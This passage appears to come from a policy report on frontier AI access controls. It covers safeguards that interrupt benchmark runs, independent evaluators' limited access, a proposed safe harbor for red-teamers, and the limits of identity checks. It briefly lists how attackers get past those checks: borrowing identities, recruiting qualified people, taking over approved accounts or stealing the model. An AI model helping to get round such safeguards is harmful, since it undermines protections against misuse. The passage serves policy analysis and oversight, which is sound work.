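Limits on access particularly affect independent evaluators, who check whether a company's claims about its model are true. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well an agent does computer tasks by typing commands, Anthropic reports a score of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5. The safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished those tasks. Anthropic can estimate the effect of the safeguards by comparing the two versions. An outsider who can use only Fable 5 can record when Opus 4.8 takes over, but can't find out how well Fable 5 would have done without the interruptions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI kept such a record. Under the silent safeguard, an outsider testing AI development tasks could not have recorded the interruptions either.

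Anthropic lets some of the evaluators it selects test versions of a model that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. The system card includes results from the UK AI Security Institute and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Researchers who aren't invited don't get this access, and they may break the terms of service by checking whether a safeguard works, because the test requires sending requests the company bans.

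In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies make two commitments to researchers who test their systems in good faith and follow the usual rules for disclosing flaws. The companies would promise not to sue these researchers and not to suspend their accounts. To keep attackers from claiming the same protection, an independent body such as a university could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

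A promise not to sue carries little risk for a company, because it can still take action against anyone who causes harm. A promise not to suspend accounts is riskier, since a suspension may be the quickest way to stop a real attack. If an outside body decides who gets this protection, the risk is smaller and the company can't exclude a critic, but some people may again be unable to pass the check.

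Companies have adopted narrower versions of the idea. In June, Anthropic announced a programme for researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. This helps the company fix its filters, but not researchers who need many requests or the model's probabilities to study a different subject, such as whether the model gives worse answers to certain groups of users.

### Whether the checks stop determined attackers

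OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect its identity checks to prevent all misuse. Attackers can borrow an identity, recruit someone who qualifies or take over an approved account. Approved accounts become more attractive targets as they gain more access, which is presumably why OpenAI and Anthropic both require secure sign-in. Anthropic also requires approved organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working.

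The expected-cost rule gives an idea of how good the checks need to be. In the earlier example, the average request's probability of being harmful was ten times the threshold for blocking by default. If a miss did the same harm with approved users, the checks would have to make the harmful share of their requests ten times smaller to reach that threshold. But approved users get more capable help, so a miss could do more harm, and the checks would then have to be stricter. No provider has published misuse rates for verified and unverified users, so outsiders can't tell whether the programmes achieve this.

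Identity checks probably work best against opportunists, who may give up when a provider asks for a passport, and against people who need to open hundreds of accounts. They do less against a government, which can issue genuine passports and register genuine companies. Anthropic judged in June that a well-resourced state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the model. Someone running a stolen copy would face no rate limits, withheld outputs or identity checks. Anthropic did not think such states were making it a priority to obtain these capabilities.
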